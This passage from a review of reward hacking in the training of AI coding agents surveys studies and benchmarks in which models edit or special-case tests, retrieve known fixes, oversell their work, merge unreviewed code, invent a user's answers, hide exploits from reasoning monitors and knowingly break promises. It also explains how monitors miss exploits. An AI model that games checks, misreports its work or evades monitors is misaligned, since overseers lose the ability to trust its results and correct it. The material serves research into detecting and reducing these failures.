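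OpenAI does not report a training run without the reward, so readers can't separate the effect of RL from that of the reused data. Either way, removing a faulty reward does not undo its effects if earlier models' outputs remain in the training data. A habit of overstating confidence could spread in the same way as the harmless mentions of goblins, and it would be harder to detect because developers couldn't find it by searching for a word.

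### Limits in place of prices

A weighted sum puts a price on harm. If passing the tests earns 1 and deleting a user's file costs 0.1, deletion pays whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. A constraint sets a limit instead:

maximise average reward while average deletions per rollout ≤ d

A common way to train with such a limit is to subtract λ · deletions from the reward and adjust the price λ after each batch:

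new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured deletions − d))

The penalty weight rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit, at a rate set by η. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in a similar way to hold the KL divergence near its target. The developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable but does not have to guess which penalty weight will keep harm to that level.

A limit on the average number of deleted files can still allow harm. One rollout that deletes 1,000 files counts the same as 1,000 rollouts that delete one each. The policy can also stay within the limit by doing something equally harmful that isn't counted, such as overwriting a file with blanks.

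Another form of constraint is a gate, which pays nothing unless a condition holds. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on long sequences of changes, uses one for tasks that ask for faster code. The reward is

r = c · v

where c is 1 if the code gives correct results and v is 1 if its speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Fast but incorrect code earns 0, whereas a sum with equal weights would pay half. The correctness check also covers functions from earlier steps, so the agent generally can't pass by breaking previous work.

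The remaining weakness is that the formula counts any function that has become slower as unchanged when it takes the geometric mean of the speedups for each function. If an agent makes one function nine times as fast and another half as fast, the measured speedup is √(9 × 1) = 3, but the true speedup is √(9 × 0.5), or about 2.1. A gate stops the policy from trading correctness for speed, but the reward will still be wrong if either is measured badly.

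### The Qwen Team's experiments with coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* judges a reward by whether it is practical to use at scale, reflects what the user wants and stays reliable when a policy is optimized against it. The Qwen Team argues that most graders meet only two of these criteria. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what the user wants. Model judges check more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to grade every rollout.

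For bug fixes in real software projects, the tests check only the final code, so the team examined the steps Qwen-Turbo took to produce it. Overall, 60.0% of the model's attempts passed. The pass rate was 41.5% for attempts that tampered with the evaluation software and 72.3% for those that retrieved an existing solution.

The team takes the low figure as a sign that securing the environment had made tampering less rewarding. Another possible explanation is that the model tampers mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly. RL compares attempts at the same task, so if honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time and attempts that tamper pass 41.5% of the time, training will still reinforce tampering.

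The team then added a monitor to RL. It checks the commands, network access and edits in each rollout for known shortcuts, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. Matching rollouts receive a penalty. Periodically, a reviewing agent searches new rollouts for shortcuts the monitor misses, and the team adds them to the monitor. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

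| | RL without monitor | RL with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained with the monitor passed less often overall, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without it. But without the monitor, the share of passes with no detected shortcuts fell sharply late in training, even though the pass rate could stay high.

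However, the policy may still have taken shortcuts that the monitoring missed. The same kind of monitoring supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement, so a policy that learned to avoid detection would appear to take none. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this problem in its experiments, where penalties prevented the hacks that the monitor detected but the model still learned the hacks it missed.

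The Qwen Team also used feedback from the company's senior engineers who worked with a coding assistant. A model labelled 535,737 exchanges according to the engineers' reactions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because people who get what they want usually move on to the next task. The team trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to a reference model. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

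The paper calls users the most faithful judges, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o episode. Engineers who soon find out whether code works may be harder to please with flattery than people asking for personal advice. The training also used recorded conversations, so the policy could not be rewarded for finding new ways to please the engineers.

### Does checking become the bottleneck?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than producing one, although checking is often easier in other problems, such as Sudoku. Models can now produce large programs easily, but grading them requires working out what the user wanted, including things the user never wrote down. If the grader stays the same while the policy improves, the policy either learns to exploit the grader's errors or passes so often that the reward no longer distinguishes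 good work from better work. The Qwen Team concludes that developers must keep improving the grader along with the policy.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also finds that verifying behaviour often limits agent training more than raw capability does. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) expects that checking code, rather than writing it, may increasingly become the bottleneck.

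The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The theorem adds little to the argument, because it applied just as much when models were weak, and a useful grader only has to be right about the programs the policy writes.

The main reply is that better models also make better graders, and the Qwen Team's own results partly support it. The team asked four models to evaluate software projects that other models had built from 104 written specifications. For each specification, the evaluator chose the best of up to four projects, and the projects' unit tests determined the right choice. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 70.4% of the time, Qwen 3.7 Plus 67.3%, the older Qwen 3.6 Plus 62.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%.

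The evaluators' instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Early evaluators often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it or explained away failing tests. Better instructions raised one evaluator's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules then lowered it to 59.6%.

These evaluators graded fixed collections of projects, and no policy was learning to exploit them. The team did use an evaluator to select examples for fine-tuning, and the final score was 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. That is weak evidence, because another run in the same comparison moved by 3.6 points between two successive checkpoints. Gao and colleagues' finding that overoptimisation is less severe with larger reward models supports the reply more directly, though their policies were far weaker than today's agents.

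A more capable grader can correct reasoning mistakes, but it can't supply missing information. The Qwen Team tested a judge that decided whether tests matched a task description. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 76.3 with Qwen-Plus and 75.0 with the more capable Qwen-Max. Giving Qwen-Max worked examples and the correct solution raised the score to 81.2. If the only record of what a maintainer wanted is in a private discussion, a better model will still have to guess.

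This suggests the reply works best when the grader has something the policy lacks, such as a reference solution, hidden tests or more time to investigate. It is weakest when both are versions of the same model, because they may share blind spots. Developers can check which case they are in by having people review random samples of passing rollouts throughout training. If people reject a growing share of those passes, the policy is improving faster than its grader.

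## Reward hacking: how often it happens and what reduces it

Researchers have measured reward hacking during training, on tests of finished models and in users' sessions, and a rate from one setting does not carry over to another. During training, an exploit that earns reward becomes more common with the next update. When a finished model is tested, its parameters no longer change, so the rate depends on the behaviour the model has already learned and on the loopholes in the test. Users' sessions usually have no score to hack, so researchers look for related behaviour, such as an agent claiming that tests passed when it never ran them.

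### During training

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reward hacking in the training of a coding model that was later released. The team trained several specialist versions and combined their skills in one model. The software engineering specialist learned by RL to fix real bugs in open-source projects. The correct fixes are already public, so an agent that can find one doesn't need to work it out.

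The team knew this and removed from each sandbox the links and saved history that led to the fix. In later stages of RL, the agents learned to restore the connection or to download the project's history in other ways. Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team could not cut it off. Instead, the team added a blocker, which stops any command that combines a link to a code repository with a network tool and tells the agent the action is prohibited.

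In a run without the blocker, the agent increasingly retrieved known fixes as it became more capable. The average attempt in a separate run with the blocker grew from 50 turns to 130 over the course of RL. The report gives no hacking rate for either run, and its statement that the blocker "effectively eliminated" hacking rests on the team's own reading of an unstated number of rollouts. The company later published rates for a similar comparison in *The Verification Horizon*, where adding a monitor to RL almost eliminated passes with a detected shortcut.

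Hacking rates can be much higher in environments that researchers build to be hackable. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Qwen3-4B reached a hacking rate of 79% and Qwen3-8B reached 75% under RL without any countermeasure. These figures show how far an exploit can spread when the loophole stays open, but they don't indicate how many loopholes a commercial training run contains.

### On tests after training

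Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by having a model alter the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so that no honest solution can pass. In the calendar task, an altered test might require 1900 to be a leap year. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop if the tests conflict with it, so any pass counts as cheating.

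The benchmark has 103 hard programming problems and 349 bug fixes in real projects. Each comes in two versions, one that changes a single expected test result and one that adds a test contradicting an existing one. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug fixes with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the programming problems with one changed result. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tests or returned different outputs for the same input.

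In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested whether models cheat when an honest solution exists. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up code, with instructions that did not mention cheating. Thaman then applied fixed rules to the record of each run to detect exploits, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the output of a skipped step. Each task also had a hard version, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes.

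| Model | Standard tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Only the large differences are reliable. Each model had about 275 scored observations, and some of the small rates do not fit the stated sample sizes. For example, Thaman lists a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family of tasks, but a single exploit in the 60 steps tested would be 1.7%. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

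Exploits were more common when Thaman joined tasks into chains, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first that agents cannot check themselves, and Thaman suggests that this makes shortcuts more attractive. Part of the increase would be expected anyway, because longer chains give agents more chances to cheat and each chain counts as one observation. A 1.7% chance of cheating at each step gives about an 8% chance of cheating at least once in five steps, which is close to the average Thaman reports for five-step chains.

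*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's scores on two sets of tests. Agents worked from written specifications to build 30 programs, ranging from a 1,500-line parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. They could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that used those features in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some programs over 25,000 lines, which passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

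Some of this gap came from cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. But a gap also appears when an agent builds every feature without cheating and fails to make them work together, so the measure mixes exploits with ordinary bugs.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants an optional shortcut in each of its machine-learning tasks. Its judge classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as hacking, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they can. That claim seems too strong, because the tasks are synthetic with only three kinds of planted exploit, and real loopholes may be harder to notice.

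Evaluators have also found high rates of reward hacking in tests that they did not design to tempt models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, so METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

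Rogero also describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. This is a problem because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether Claude can produce the fix itself, though looking up an existing fix is often sensible in ordinary work.

### Why the studies disagree about stronger models

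Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Thaman's results show no simple relation between capability and cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never used a detected exploit on the standard versions of the tasks, while the other did so in 11.8% of cases.

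Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. *ImpossibleBench* counts only cheating that works, so its rate is

share of tasks on which the model tries to cheat × share of those attempts that succeed

Suppose a weaker model tries to cheat on 80% of tasks and succeeds in 50% of those attempts, while a stronger one tries on 50% and succeeds in 90%. The measured rates are 40% and 45%, so the stronger model appears to cheat more although it tries less often. *SpecBench* tends instead to make weaker models look worse, because they write more programs whose parts do not fit together, and each of these widens the gap whether or not the model took a shortcut. Thaman's rules detect the exploit itself, so they are the best of the three measures for comparing how inclined models are to cheat, despite the small samples.

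The results on task difficulty also seem to conflict. In Thaman's tests, every model hacked more on the hard versions of tasks, which made honest work harder but left the exploits unchanged. Zhong and colleagues used impossible tasks and saw more cheating on those that were easier in their original form. Honest work fails on an impossible task however easy the original was, but a complicated project may still take longer to understand well enough to cheat. Both results fit the idea that models cheat when an exploit is easy compared with honest work, and neither supports a general rule about hard tasks.

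### In users' sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and others from Transluce's own staff. Transluce looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the work without permission, for example by merging code that has not had its required review.

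In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. In one example, an agent had to interview a user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions.

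In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts against written rubrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe finding. This procedure does more to prevent false accusations than missed cases. The judges had particular trouble with omissions, such as an agent calling its work ready without mentioning that it had skipped a review.

The 1.9% rate of monitor evasion depends heavily on one user, whose sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases. Without that user, the rate would be around 1%, or somewhat higher if the user also contributed a large share of all sessions. This user's projects had unusually explicit review rules, which gave agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than 1.9%.

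A rate of 2% in use therefore does not contradict the 57% on *BAITBENCH*, which puts a loophole in every task and counts any use of it. The sessions also cannot show which models behave better, because people chose different models for different work.

### Whether RL causes the behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model before and after RL. *Countdown-Code* (2026) did this with three Qwen models, using an environment designed for studying hacking. The researchers fine-tuned each model on synthetic examples, trained it by RL, and measured hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 38% after RL, but that increase includes the effect of fine-tuning, which also raised hacking rates.

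These results show that RL in a hackable environment can increase hacking elsewhere. To show that RL increases hacking even when its graders are sound, researchers would need to repeat the training in a repaired environment and compare the results.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models found a large gap in exploit rates, but it is weaker evidence. V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, and the rates were 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. But R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, whereas V3 had mainly supervised fine-tuning. The gap could come from R1-Zero's RL, its lack of supervised fine-tuning, or both. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational.

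Thaman also finds that within each company's range, models that rely more on RL for reasoning hack more. For example, GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. These models differ in many other ways too. Models with very low rates were also trained partly with RL, so RL does not inevitably produce a model that exploits tests often.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce hacking through RL that largely failed. Its roughly 750 coding problems cover 26 types of exploit. Each type has a flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a solution is genuine. The lab trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using many variations of RL. The gap between the two checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the gap came from honest attempts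 with bugs that the flawed checkers missed. The models learned to hack at high rates only when the instructions told them to look for hacks.

EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models tended not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the rest. When asked to hack, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were about equally capable, each finding about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

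However, *From Rebound to Remedy* shows that Qwen 3 models can learn to hack from RL. The results probably differ because of how easily the policy can find an exploit. EleutherAI's models had to work out many different exploits from hints, so RL may have had few successful ones to reinforce.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its models learned about possible exploits in advance, from their instructions or from synthetic training documents about the testing environment. RL then produced hacking in all four models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

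RL can increase hacking once a policy has found an exploit that earns reward. How quickly that happens depends on the model and the environment, so EleutherAI's failure is no reason to expect a long commercial run to be safe. With more rollouts, a more capable policy may find an exploit that was previously too rare to learn.

### Repairing environments and hiding tests

Thaman provides the clearest evidence for repairing environments. Thaman retested all 13 models in a hardened environment that randomised intermediate results, checked each step, protected the grading files and limited what agents could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single measure reduced exploits as much as the full set, though stricter boundaries around the grader reduced them by 41.5% and limiting file access by 36.9%.

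The experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it shows that repairs remove opportunities for exploits but not whether they make models less inclined to seek them. Repairs during training should have a greater effect, because an exploit that never works earns no reward. Even so, training can accidentally reinforce a blocked attempt. If the agent tries a prohibited route, is refused and then solves the task honestly, an algorithm such as GRPO gives the prohibited attempt the same positive advantage as the honest work. A developer can avoid this by penalising the tokens of the blocked command or leaving them out of the update.

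Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on *ImpossibleBench*'s bug-fixing tasks to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, where agents use test results to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on the solvable tasks. Read-only access reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code to fit the tests they could read.

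Hidden tests also need to be thorough, since RL can reinforce a patch, like the special case for 1900 in the calendar task, that passes them without solving the whole problem. *SpecBench* suggests keeping a second set of hidden tests out of the reward, since a growing gap between scores on the two sets would indicate that the reward no longer reflects the quality of the work.

A developer can also reduce hacking by changing the RL update while leaving the flaw in place. *From Rebound to Remedy* tests Advantage Modification, which adjusts the advantages assigned to rollouts. The more effective version multiplies the advantages by a factor instead of adding a term to them. It reduced hacking from 79% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 75% to 16% in Qwen3-8B. Scores on LeetCode programming problems also rose, from 11.5 to 20.1 for the 4B model and from 14.0 to 24.5 for the 8B model, as one would expect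 if the models had been cheating instead of learning to solve the problems. But hacking in about one attempt in six is still a lot, and removing the loophole would be better if the developer can find it.

### Instructions and permission to stop

Telling a model not to cheat has had very different effects in different studies. On *ImpossibleBench*'s programming problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. On the benchmark's bug-fixing tasks, they reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. On *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

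METR's figures from 2025, which Rogero reproduces, show even less effect. A model hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack and 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs for each wording. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences, including the apparent increase to 95%.

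The strictest *ImpossibleBench* instructions forbid cheating and tell the model to stop and explain the problem if the tests are wrong, which gives it a legitimate way to finish. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of such an option separately by letting agents end the task with a request for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory bug fixes fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Scores on solvable tasks fell slightly because agents sometimes gave up on them.

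Letting agents submit again after seeing which tests had failed raised average cheating on the same tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the share of ordinary tasks they solved from 80% to 83%.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instructions prohibiting reward hacking delayed it and made it less common but did not prevent it. If a prohibited exploit still earns full reward during RL, each successful use trains the policy to ignore the prohibition.

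### Monitoring actions and reasoning

A monitor, usually another model, reads the transcript of a model's attempt at a task and flags suspected cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors on transcripts known to contain successful cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the programming problems. On the bug fixes, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some of the missed cases, the cheating model gave a plausible excuse. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its task and said the code was necessary for compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted this.

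A monitor can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the exploit as a practical way to save time. The other 28% had no explicit rationale, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have little evidence of those exploits.

Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward is risky, because models penalised for bad reasoning can learn to hide it while they continue to hack. This is Rogero's summary of a finding that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

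Penalizing flagged reasoning can teach a model to disguise its exploits, because the policy gradient reinforces behavior that earns more reward. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn 0.2 on average, an exploit earns 1, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever a monitor flags the reasoning. If the monitor catches 90% of openly planned exploits, they earn 0.1 on average, which is less than honest work. If it catches only 10% of exploits with innocent-looking reasoning, those earn 0.9. Training will therefore tend to favor disguised exploits over honest work if disguised exploits appear in the rollouts.

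Later work suggests that reasoning can be misleading even without such a penalty. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, nothing in the training rewarded concealment, but the models' reasoning often concealed or misdescribed the hacks in their code. When the researchers checked whether one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had forgotten what counts as a hack, it still identified the exploits correctly, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

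Developers need to monitor a model's code and commands as well as its reasoning. Penalising the actions a monitor flags can also fail, because the policy can learn exploits that the monitor misses, as happened in the *Gradient Routing* experiments. A developer who trains against one monitor can look for those exploits with a second, different monitor that is kept out of the reward.

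## What models learn about being graded

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking when it chooses its behaviour based on what it thinks its grader rewards. Such a model can pass every test and set off no monitor. The definition covers graders in training and safety tests, as well as monitors after release. The paper treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by setting, so a model might seek reward strongly in coding tasks and hardly at all in conversation.

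### Why the two kinds of model look alike

If the calendar tests check the general leap-year rule, a model whose goal is a working calendar and one whose goal is to pass the tests write the same fix and receive the same reward, so training does not favour either goal.

More varied training fixed the agents that ran past the coin, but it may not fix reward-seeking. Each new environment has its own grader, and a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will get full marks there too.

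The two models behave differently when no grader is present, or when the grader is easy to fool. Safety evaluations may not reveal this difference in advance, because they are also graded and a reward-seeking model has reason to do well on them. Safety training has a similar weakness. A model that loses reward for lying might become more honest, or it might learn only that lying loses reward in that kind of task.

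### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The obvious test for reward-seeking is to tell the model in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things, and see which it follows. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise this as a test. In one of their hand-picked transcripts, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users would prefer. In another, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, so the test would have wrongly classified it as not seeking reward.

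Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs before the test. Synthetic document fine-tuning continues next-token training on invented memos, articles and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The researchers make two copies of a model. One copy trains on documents in which OpenAI's grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership favours ordinary loops. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

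gap = share of comprehensions when the grader favours them − share when the grader favours loops

Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how a model responds, so the copy cannot simply imitate a model in the text.

An earlier version did not work because the documents described only one party's preference. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and wrote comprehensions. Documents that give two parties opposing preferences remove this ambiguity.

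To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always matched the party each version was trained to please. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. They may be right, but this kind of error could make a model trained to please users look like a reward-seeker. Comparing one model before and after training is safer than relying on a single measurement, because a bias in the documents would affect both measurements.

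### Reward-seeking during the o3 run

The main experiment makes such a comparison at four checkpoints of a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

When the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, the gap in its favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gap changed little in conflicts between users, leadership and the invented law, so a general increase in responsiveness to documents about preferences does not fully explain the growth. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, including ordinary programming exercises.

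Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and its supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
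|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. In one late transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure and reasoned that the grader runs unit tests. It then called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

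The late model already broke promises close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Documents saying that leadership wanted honesty hardly changed this rate, while documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. In a second task, where the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the effects of the two sets was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

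Because this run had no safety training, the 87% does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also studied only one run, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a poor set of documents. A more capable model might also notice that the belief was implanted. The researchers searched their transcripts for doubts about the belief and found no clear cases, but the search would miss any doubts a model did not write down.

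Other developers' models show signs of the same thing. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because a model can think about its grader without letting that affect what it does.

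### What training on exploits adds

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, by RL on coding tasks where the models could earn reward by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues tested both models before and after this training. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

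The documents never mentioned editing tests, which is unrelated to a preference for comprehensions. This suggests that GPT-OSS had learned something broader than one specific behavior. Kimi's smaller shift is harder to interpret. Redwood also thought that Kimi had absorbed the training less, but Kimi might have had less reason to follow the grader in the documents because it was OpenAI's and Kimi comes from another company.

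### Does hacking spread to other misconduct?

Following a grader's taste in code is very different from sabotage. Some researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat will also start to deceive or harm people in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models trained by supervised fine-tuning to write insecure code without telling the user.

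That result depends heavily on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, whose deception score rose by 23.1 percentage points. Of 12 open models from four families, only two very large ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs of the experiment.

Two open experiments have tested whether cheating learned through RL spreads in the same way. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the effect in early 2026 with public models and tools. Their environments had three exploits that worked on any problem, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In some runs, they described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits. The second experiment used RL alone. Nobody told the models about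 any exploit, and cheating in the environments required many different ones.

| | UK AI Security Institute | RL-only experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Source of the exploits | Prompts or synthetic documents | Found during RL |
| Exploits | Three, easily memorised | Many, some specific to a task |
| Learned to hack | Most runs | Both models |
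| Other misconduct | Some, very uneven | Almost none |

The first result was less general than the averages suggest. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misconduct rate of 12.8% across six tests, but 10.8 of those percentage points came from one test, in which it framed a colleague in 65% of trials. The documents also raised the misconduct scores of two of the four models before any RL, so RL was not the only cause.

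In the second experiment, GPT-OSS learned to bypass the tests completely by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also cheated more in coding environments they had not trained on. But they scored about zero on the same six kinds of misconduct test, apart from a failing that Kimi already had. Telling a model during training that cheating was a sign of misalignment, while still rewarding the cheating, did not produce wider misconduct either.

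The experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model tested in both, showed little or no wider misconduct in either. Most of the evidence of wider misconduct comes from Olmo models that had not been through full post-training, whereas GPT-OSS and Kimi had. Earlier training may therefore give a model a settled character that RL on exploits does not change. It does not prevent all misalignment, however, because supervised training on insecure code misaligned both GPT-OSS and Kimi.

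The difference between supervised training and RL could matter here. Supervised training pushes a model towards text it would not have written, and the model can make such text more likely by acting like a different kind of assistant. RL strengthens what the model already produces, which may include cheating by an otherwise ordinary assistant. Neither experiment tests this explanation, and neither covers a commercial developer's own training runs, which use different environments, models and amounts of RL.

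A near-zero score for misconduct is also limited reassurance, because most tests of character do not offer a reward for misconduct. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, hacking training greatly increased GPT-OSS's sensitivity to its grader. There was also more reward-seeking in the RL-only experiment where the route to reward was easy to guess. A model like that can break a promise without malice if it believes that doing so will be rewarded.

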